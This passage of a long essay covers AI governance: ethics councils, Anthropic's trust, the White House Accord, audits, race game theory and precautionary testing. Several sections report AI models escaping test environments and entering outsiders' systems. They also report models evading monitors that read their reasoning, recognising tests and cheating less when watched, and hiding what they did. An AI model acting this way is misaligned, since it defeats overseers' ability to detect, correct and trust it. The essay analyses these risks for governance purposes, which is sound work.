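Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debate to buy time, distract the public and put off effective regulation. He was less critical of politicians, who he thought set up ethics committees because the issues are complicated and they don't know what else to do. He called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

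This charge of ethics washing overlaps with Braun and colleagues' thesis but is easier to refute. The charge is that people use ethics to avoid binding rules, and it is weaker here because binding rules followed five years later, in an Act whose preamble refers to the guidelines. A narrower charge, that the guidelines delayed or softened the law, could still hold. But the bill came only two years after the guidelines, which is quick for the EU, and nobody knows what the Commission would have proposed without them. Braun and colleagues' thesis does not depend on anyone wanting to avoid rules, so a law full of conditions would not refute it, though the Act's eight outright bans are more of a problem for it.

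The legal scholar Elettra Bietti responded to the wider suspicion of ethics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agrees that technology companies use the language of ethics to make self-regulation look acceptable. But she thinks many critics treat ethics as nothing more than that, and so dismiss moral philosophy along with corporate advisory boards. She calls this "ethics bashing". In her view, moral philosophy is a way of examining what people take for granted, including the reasons a company gives for having an ethics board.

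Metzinger's own case supports Bietti. He objected to the guidelines as a moral philosopher, because he thought some things are wrong whatever the safeguards, and he wanted industry to have less control over ethics. People can hardly accuse a group of faking ethical reflection without some idea of what genuine reflection is. But Bietti's reply doesn't show that an official group is a good place for that reflection, and the argument over the red lines suggests that such a group can leave good philosophical work out of its final advice.

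### A private successor to Bush's bioethics council

The United States has no presidential ethics commission that could take up AI. On 23 February 2026, a think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, launched its own Council on AI Ethics, modelled on the bioethics council that Leon Kass first chaired for President Bush. Its nineteen members include philosophers, theologians, lawyers, engineers and an Air Force officer. Two of them, Yuval Levin and O. Carter Snead, worked on the staff of Bush's council. Anthony Mills, who leads the new council, said its goal was "not to forge artificial consensus" and that it welcomed dissent (Gervasini, 2026, *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*).

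The founding document is *Off-Loading Ourselves*, which Boyd wrote with contributions from two other members. Boyd observes that many councils already debate job losses, bias and the trade-off between speed and safety. He argues that people should better understand who they are and who they hope to become before they decide what to do about AI. Evans calls this kind of debate "thick" and would presumably welcome it.

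It is less clear that Braun and colleagues would. The council wants to get beyond "the familiar polarity between rapid technological development and precautionary restraint". That could lead to better questions, but a council that treats restraint as outdated may never ask whether a particular system should exist. Its members could also spend years discussing what it means to be human, and companies could release a dozen new models in that time.

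The membership suggests the opposite. Boyd works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. At the launch he said he did not want his children's future "determined simply by a handful of people" who build whatever is most efficient and powerful. Another member, Matthew Crawford, urged everyone to think about AI in terms of political economy, meaning who gains money and power from it, a subject that proper talk excludes, according to Braun and colleagues.

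Bush's council had a president's support but little effect on policy, and Congress ignored its advice on cloning. The new council has no official sponsor, so nobody has asked for its opinion. But no official can narrow its questions or dismiss its members at a day's notice. Mills wants it to reach parents, teachers and business leaders as well as lawmakers, and that may be realistic, since *Beyond Therapy* was probably more successful with readers than with Congress.

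### The UN panel and the call for a framework within a year

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty experts assess evidence about what AI can do and what harm it may cause, so it is not strictly an ethics council. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can update the Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript of one of these briefings.

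Formally, this is the technical model again, but both co-chairs have taken public positions on AI. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, warned at the launch of the panel's July report that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits.

The panel's first short study dealt with the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in the incident. The panel's immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that today's training methods may produce agents that pursue aims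 nobody gave them, break safety rules they know about, and hide what they have done. If so, future agents might understand a safeguard and plan around it.

The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Regulators often made that mistake in the disputes over BSE and asbestos. The panel's mandate keeps it from saying what governments should forbid, but it came close to criticising how companies build these systems when Bengio said that the incident "raises serious questions" about how they train agents.

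The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting in Geneva as the first at which all UN members gathered specifically to discuss governing AI. In a speech that year, published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres said the choice lay "between governing by design — and drifting". On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

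A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and a framework for managing risks assumes that the technology will be developed. Groups outside government have made more specific demands. In September, three of them published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. The statement refers to an earlier appeal for "red lines", the phrase that Metzinger's colleagues had removed. The AI Act's bans came about in a similar way, after official advisers declined to name practices that should be stopped and campaigners and members of parliament named them instead.

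### What two citizens' juries decided

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen to reflect the population to hear evidence and reach conclusions. In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and a health research centre commissioned two small ones, known as citizens' juries. Each jury had eighteen members and sat for five days. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

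The jurors considered four decisions that an AI system might make: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, selecting job applicants, and choosing which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme. For each decision they voted on three systems, ranging from the most accurate, which could not explain its results, to the least accurate, which explained them best.

In the two medical cases the jurors preferred accuracy. A stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis. In the cases about job applicants and offenders, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy, because a rejected applicant can learn from it and others can use it to spot bias. This was a useful correction, because many experts at the time talked about explanation as a general duty. In its 2020 guidance, the regulator tells organisations to consider the setting of a decision when they explain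 it.

These jurors came to appreciate the difficulties, but they also voted, and their votes varied sensibly with the case. However, all three options were AI systems, so nobody could vote to leave the decision to a person. The organisers had a good reason for this, since the regulator needed to know about explanations. Even so, a question can disappear this way without anyone suppressing it. Organisers can avoid this, as they did in GM Nation?, where the public helped to choose the questions.

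### How AI differs from embryo research

Warnock's committee could write a rule about one object, the human embryo, and one day, the fourteenth. AI has no equivalent, because the same general-purpose model may draft letters, read medical scans and help somebody break into a computer. Legislators therefore tend to prohibit particular uses rather than the underlying model, as in all eight of the AI Act's prohibitions. The Act's closest equivalent to the fourteen-day limit is its threshold for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A developer who passes the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but can continue the work, whereas an embryo researcher must stop at day fourteen.

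Governments also have less control over AI developers than they had over stem cell researchers. The European and American disputes over embryonic stem cells were largely about public funding, which a government could refuse if it objected to the research. Private companies fund the most advanced AI themselves, employ many of the people who understand it best, and have set up their own ethics boards. A public council therefore competes with advisers who are much closer to the decisions.

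AI is also developing faster than embryo research did. Six years passed between Warnock's report and the Act that followed, and scientists needed another quarter of a century to come near the limit. The Commission's AI bill of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared the next year, while the bill was still being negotiated. A new generation of models would now arrive during an eighteen-month review like the Nuffield Council's. This pace makes provisional advice more reasonable for AI than it was for embryos, and is also one argument for slowing development.

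British scientists need a licence from the HFEA to work with human embryos, but no authority in Europe or the United States has to approve the training of a new AI model. A licensing authority can act on ethics advice by writing it into the next licence. The EU's AI Act provides a partial substitute for licensing. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk, and the Commission can then investigate and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

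That panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A separate forum, which includes companies and civil society, had met a week earlier, on the day of the joint statement, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The panel's scientists can raise an alert, which gives them a more direct way to bring about a refusal than the EGE has ever had, although the Commission still decides whether to act.

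## AI companies' ethics boards, trusts and outside auditors

When the European Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, it governs the technology directly. Most oversight of AI is indirect. A company writes its own safety rules, and a board, a trust or an auditor checks how it applies them. Mitchell Dean's phrase "the government of government" seems to fit this arrangement, though the supervisors only govern if they can change what the company does. Whether they can depends on what information they get, who makes the decisions, what they can stop, and what happens when the company ignores them.

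### Designing a company ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) is the fullest guide to setting up such a body. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier wrote it for companies that build the most advanced AI. A company has to choose the board's task, legal form, members, decision rule and resources, and they judge each choice by whether it would reduce the risk of serious harm to large numbers of people.

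The board might advise the directors, review new models before release, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers. Reviewing releases is probably the most useful, because the company can still hold a model back at that point. An extra check can also do harm, because a safety team that expects the board to catch mistakes may look less carefully itself.

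A board of employees knows what happens inside the company, but management can dissolve it, and a member who objects too often may suffer for it. A separate organisation can hold the company to a contract, but it relies largely on what the company tells it. Management can withhold a finding or make it hard to find in a very long document.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the board's first members, that the board choose their successors, and that the company be unable to remove anyone for a decision it dislikes. They also warn that highly controversial appointees can put off other candidates and damage the board's credibility. The warning is sensible, but a company that follows it will end up with moderate members, which is the first mark of proper talk, whether or not the company wants to protect its technology.

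Voting rules matter more than they seem to, because a board that needs a very large majority to object may never do so. In 2023 the only company ethics board that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. Even so, if Meta defied the board, it would at worst be liable for breach of contract.

Schuett and colleagues also consider letting a company's directors override its ethics board if at least the same percentage of them vote to do so. If eight of eleven ethics board members (73 per cent) voted to delay a release, six of seven directors would have to vote to go ahead, because five would be only 71 per cent.

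Meta's board had a budget of $20 million a year. Meta paid the money into a trust several years in advance, which made it harder to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board had two official meetings a year.

### Two boards that fell apart

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people it had chosen from outside the company. They were to meet four times a year to discuss the ethics of AI and other new technologies, and publish a summary. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and another ran a drone company. Employees petitioned Google to remove James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher,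 announced his resignation on Twitter. Google closed the council in early April, about a week after announcing it and before it had met.

The council gave no advice, so nobody can say whether Google would have followed it. Google would have decided what to show the council and could have ignored its conclusions. Because Google needed its employees, they had more power over the council than the council would have had over Google. President Bush's bioethics council faced similar complaints about its conservative members but lasted almost eight years because the president wanted it. A company that depends on its staff's goodwill may find it much harder to keep the kind of politically mixed board that Brown recommends.

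Axon's board lasted longer and did give advice. In June 2022 the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, for use against gunmen in schools, without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned over this. They said that only weeks before, a majority of the board had advised against even a small trial with police. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, but it was also facing wide public criticism, so it's hard to say how much the board contributed to that decision.

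Axon's case fits poorly with Braun and colleagues' thesis. The members of its ethics board were moderate and paid by the company, yet they considered refusal and recommended it. But the company did not have to wait for their answer, and they could restrain it only by resigning.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Schuett and colleagues suggest further research on letting an ethics board appoint some of a company's directors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an arrangement of this kind. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, in which trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

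Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes its current governance structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. These shares carry no right to profits and no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally.

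On those other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. A company that the seven co-founders control owns that share, so they can outvote everyone else combined.

The trustees choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive or delay a model's release, and they can replace directors who refuse to act. The trustees do not vote on releases themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. Anthropic says the trustees also advise its leaders. The trust is designed so that trustees have no financial interest in the company.

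The case for the trust is that it protects directors who put safety first. Investors in an ordinary listed company could remove a board that held back a profitable product, but Anthropic's public shareholders can't. The trust can also replace most of the board, which gives it much more power than a council that meets four times a year and publishes a summary.

The trust can lose its majority on the board through a single vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust chose the directors for four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. Its three directors could therefore only tie with the other three, and they would probably have lost such a vote because the chief executive had the casting vote.

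Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can also overrule the trustees if they act together. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders keep their special vote until their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

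The directors it had elected by October give some support to this view. They included Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. But people who have run large companies may be better than safety researchers at refusing a chief executive.

Outsiders can't check much of this because the agreement that governs the trust is not public. They don't know, for example, what information the trustees have a right to see. If the trust is a form of government of government, Anthropic itself designed the body that oversees it. The trustees choose their own successors, so voters and governments have no say in who they are.

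Legal powers may also fail when somebody uses them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss him, but the staff were stronger, as at Google in 2019. Trustees who wanted to stop Anthropic from doing something its employees supported could face the same problem.

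### The White House Accord

The United States tried a broader approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and, in some cases, entered other organisations' systems.

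Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by accident.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
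3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

This arrangement is an unusually literal case of government of government. The controls govern the models, the internal team and the auditor check the controls, and the directors oversee the team and the auditor. A government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence now adds a further level. It met the companies on 3 December to agree dates for the whole structure.

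*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to have announced how it will introduce its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

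The auditors are due up to a month before the standards they will presumably audit against, which is a little odd. They also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The Accord differs from Dean's description in two ways. First, ministers in Dean's account govern indirectly because they believe they cannot control the process itself, while the Trump administration seems to do so because it thinks AI development is desirable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Second, Dean's indirect government includes penalties. A job centre that misses its targets may lose a contract, but under the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", an AI company that has no auditor on 1 January loses nothing.

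The companies might still comply because they fear something worse. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open.

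It is also unclear how much difference the government made. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI, and all three plans included independent testing and a body led by the United States. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the plans. Those companies had already proposed roughly what they later agreed to when they agreed to hire an auditor, so their agreement is weak evidence of the White House's influence. The deadline may have had more effect, since companies can support outside testing in principle for years without arranging any.

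### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

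The words "where appropriate" make the promise of testing almost impossible to break, because a company that does not test can say that testing wasn't appropriate. By contrast, anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The Paris Call is better in one respect, because alerts go to people outside the company, while the auditor's findings under the Accord's four layers go to the company's own directors. Neither agreement sets the level of danger at which a company must stop.

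AI companies made another set of promises in December. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have signed them. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on British–American relations, drafted the text. A royal invitation and two months of private negotiation are a good way to produce moderate conversation, but it is less clear that they can show whether a company's safeguards work.

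| Arrangement | Information it gets | Who decides | What it can stop | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council (2019) | Whatever Google shared | Google | Nothing | Members can resign |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Cases about posts | The board | Meta's decisions on particular posts | Breach of contract |
| Anthropic's trust | Not public | The directors, most of whom the trust elects | In principle, anything the directors can stop | The trust can replace its directors |
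| White House Accord | Findings of internal teams and auditors | Each company's directors | Nothing specified | Embarrassment, perhaps a law later |
| Paris Call | Tests "where appropriate", alerts about incidents | Each signatory | Nothing specified | Embarrassment |

### What an audit adds to talk

The best argument for auditors is that other people can check their findings. Suppose a company's software is supposed to detect any model that tries to reach the internet during a test. An auditor stages 200 attempts, and the software catches 188. If a second auditor repeats the exercise and gets a different number, somebody has made a mistake. A council's opinion that companies should proceed responsibly can't be checked this way.

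Audits might also have prevented some of the trouble that led to the Accord. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into outsiders' systems without permission. Before anyone runs a test, an auditor can find out whether the environment is properly closed off.

This makes auditing a poor fit for proper talk. An auditor does not need to be open-minded about whether the software missed twelve attempts, and the finding is not provisional in the way the French committee's positions were. Auditing is closer to the technical model and shares its weaknesses.

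The auditor in the example has found that the software misses 6 per cent of attempts. If models make fifty real attempts a year, about three will go unnoticed. Somebody still has to decide whether three is acceptable and, if it isn't, whether to improve the software or stop running the tests. The Accord has auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what is intended, so if it only meant to catch nine attempts in ten, the software passes.

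The accounting scholar Michael Power made a general version of this point in *The Audit Society* (1997), where he called auditing the "control of control". Auditors often examine an organisation's internal checks more closely than the work being checked, so a company can have excellent paperwork and a dangerous product. AI adds a difficulty that accountants don't have, because a model may behave well only while somebody is testing it, a possibility that Schuett and colleagues mentioned in 2023.

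Audits also presuppose that development of the technology will continue. Under the Accord, the response to a bad finding is to fix the problem. That is usually right, but the Accord has no layer in which anyone asks whether the company should be training the model at all, or what to do about a problem nobody knows how to fix. In this respect the Accord fits the third mark of proper talk, but it gives the public no part, unlike the bodies that Braun and colleagues studied.

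A supporter of audits could answer that findings help people make demands. It is difficult to campaign against a model because it might be dangerous, and much easier once an auditor has reported that it escaped from a closed test three times. But campaigners have to see the report first, and under the Accord's four layers, companies have no duty to publish it or give it to the government.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit are their clients. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of listed companies and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring those auditors. Under the Accord, auditors similarly report to independent directors, but nobody inspects the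 auditors.

Finding a problem also does not mean that anyone will act on it. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company had the information but lacked the power to make executives act on it.

### Powers that would make a board more than advisory

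The power to delay would probably make the most difference. A company with an advisory board can go ahead while the board is still thinking, as Axon did. If the company needed the board's agreement before releasing a model or starting a large training run, it would have to wait. Managers would then also have a reason to answer the board's questions quickly and fully, which a duty to "consult" does not give them.

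A delay needs some way to end, or one stubborn board could hold up a useful product indefinitely. The override that Schuett and colleagues describe would let the directors end it. This would work especially well if the directors also had to publish their reasons, as federal agencies did when they rejected the advice of the early-1980s bioethics commission, because they would then have to take public responsibility for the decision.

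To use the delay well, the board should also be able to demand documents, talk to staff without a manager present, and choose its own auditor. Its members would need fixed terms and funding that the company has paid in advance. A contract could provide all this, but if the only penalty for breaking it is damages, a company worth a trillion dollars may decide to break it and pay. A company would find it harder to pay its way past a public authority that can order a model off the market.

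A serious objection to giving a private board so much power is that a dozen people nobody elected would decide whether millions of others could use a new medicine or a better translator. Tallacchini's complaint that specialists have taken over questions of value would apply to them too. Schuett and colleagues recognise that a powerful board would need oversight, and mention a central "meta oversight board" for all such boards, but that would add another level of supervision. A licensing authority that answers to a parliament seems better suited to hold a power of refusal. A company board could then handle the many decisions that are too small or too urgent for that authority.

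Even a strong board can stop only its own company. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators whether or not others do, but will slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does too.

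## Precaution and the pace of AI development

A company that will slow down only if its competitors do is arguing that if it doesn't develop the technology, someone else will. Braun and colleagues encountered the same argument in disputes over embryos and genes, and they argue that reflexive government depends on this belief.

AI developers use the argument too. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they added that "American labs are not the only research labs". *Anthropic, OpenAI Float Global AI Slowdown in Strategy Posts* (gentic news) reports that both companies have also raised the idea of slowing AI down, but only through worldwide coordination by methods that nobody has identified yet. The article objects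 that this condition is impossible to meet.

Even if a rival would eventually build the same technology, the argument against pausing may be wrong about how soon. If the rival would take two years longer, a pause gives two more years to prepare.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous new system or race to build it. The invented numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's number first.

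| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An ethics council that persuaded only A to pause would achieve very little, because A would drop from 1 to 0, B would rise from 1 to 4, and B would still build the system.

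A promise to pause doesn't help, because either side gains by breaking it, but inspection can help. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *q*, early enough for the other side to start racing again, so that both end up with 1. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Even without fines, this is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement as long as *q* is above one third.

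The result depends heavily on how much winning alone is worth. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, the inspectors would have to catch more than seven in nine cheats. Even with good inspectors, a side that expects the other to race will race too, so both have to start pausing at the same time.

Winning alone may not be the best outcome for the winner. If the system might escape its makers' control, the payoff from racing alone may be only 2. Each side would then prefer to pause as long as the other does, and would race only for fear that the other will. Inspectors would still be useful, but to reassure the two sides rather than to deter them. OpenAI has given some reason to lower that payoff. In September 2026 it said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning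 AI model behaviors during testing*).

The table also treats A and B as equals who work independently. But a developer with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still finish first, and a developer who copies can't get far ahead of its source. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work on cryptography. If they are right, what "someone else" will do depends partly on what the American labs do first.

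When Germany forbade its scientists to destroy embryos for research while other countries went ahead, it risked losing some discoveries and patents, but not its security. Governments that think the loser of an AI race will be at the winner's mercy have a stronger reason to keep going than Germany had, whether or not they are right.

### When the test misses things

Precaution means waiting for better evidence instead of racing to develop AI or refusing to develop it. How good an alternative this is depends on the test that the evidence must meet.

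In the earlier release-or-wait example, a safe technology was worth 100, or 90 after a wait, and a dangerous one did 10,000 in harm. The main calculation assumed a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test catches only a share *c* of dangerous technologies, that it never fails a safe one, and that the government releases whatever passes. If *p* is the chance of danger, waiting is worth

90 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × (1 − *c*) × *p*

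If the test catches half the dangers, waiting is worth 90 − 5,090*p*. Releasing now is still worth 100 − 10,100*p*, and never releasing is worth 0. Waiting is better than releasing now if *p* is above about 0.2 per cent, and better than never releasing if *p* is below about 1.8 per cent. With the perfect test, waiting had no such upper limit.

| Share of dangers the test catches | Chance of danger at which waiting is best |
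|---|---|
| All | Above 0.1% |
| Half | 0.2% to 1.8% |
| A quarter | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| One in ten | None |

At a 2 per cent chance of danger, waiting for the perfect test was worth 88.2. Waiting for the test that catches half is worth −11.8, so the government should not release the technology. A pass from this test lowers the chance of danger from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. With a benefit of 90 and a possible harm of 10,000, release makes sense only below about 0.9 per cent, so waiting for the test would take time without changing the government's decision.

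In this example, people lose a tenth of the benefit by waiting, so a test that catches one danger in ten is never worth waiting for. Whatever the size of the benefit and the harm, a test is worth waiting for only if it catches a larger share of the dangers than the share of the benefit that people lose by waiting.

Weak tests therefore strengthen the case for releasing a system at once when the chance of danger is small, and the case for refusing to release it when the chance is larger. This is a problem for the many advisers who recommend testing a system thoroughly and then releasing it.

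### Models that recognise a test

AI models may weaken the tests they are given. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on two new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" than its predecessor. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

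A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), provides more direct evidence that behaviour changes. The researcher gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. This fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The work took a couple of days and used an artificial task, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

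Even so, these figures suggest that a test could become much less reliable if the model can detect it. If a tester runs the task ten times and raises the alarm when the model cheats at least once, a model that cheats 34 per cent of the time would set off the alarm in about 98 out of 100 such exercises. If detecting the test cut its cheating rate to 7 per cent, it would set off the alarm in about 52. Running the task fifty times would raise that to about 97, but no number of runs will help if the model never cheats when it detects a test.

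Mowshowitz expects that future Astra models will always know, unless OpenAI changes course. But he concedes that monitors who see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Company thresholds as precautionary triggers

The leading developers have their own version of precaution. They decide in advance how capable of serious harm a model must be before it needs extra protections, then test each new model against that threshold. This lets them add protections without waiting for harm to occur.

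In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the relevant biology threshold, although it had not confirmed this. This is very close to the German rule that officials may act on plausible indications of a risk. By 2026 Anthropic had a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In a review called *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

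Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models deserve the company's top rating for biological danger, "Critical", but is "not so confident that they don't". Under a strict precautionary rule, that uncertainty would be enough to require the protections that come with the rating.

Developers don't usually stop when a model passes a threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that it would still release the model broadly, giving trusted testers the most powerful cyber capabilities first. The GPT-6.2 models reached the same level, and OpenAI released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. That may be the right response if the safeguards work, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and chose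 the response itself.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The security of most online communication depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two advances in attacking cryptographic systems. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other affected a cut-down version of a common cipher. Neither threatened any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses. The world was already moving to "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, and harsh testing might show which deserve confidence.

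The companies treated their later findings very differently. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. VandeHei also reports the request and says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says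 it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

In public, the government talked mainly about defence. On 2 December the NSA called for immediately speeding up the move to post-quantum methods, and eight technology companies supported it. Officials said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but cryptocurrencies still plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that by the end of the week an official was assuring reporters that "People don't need to hoard food".

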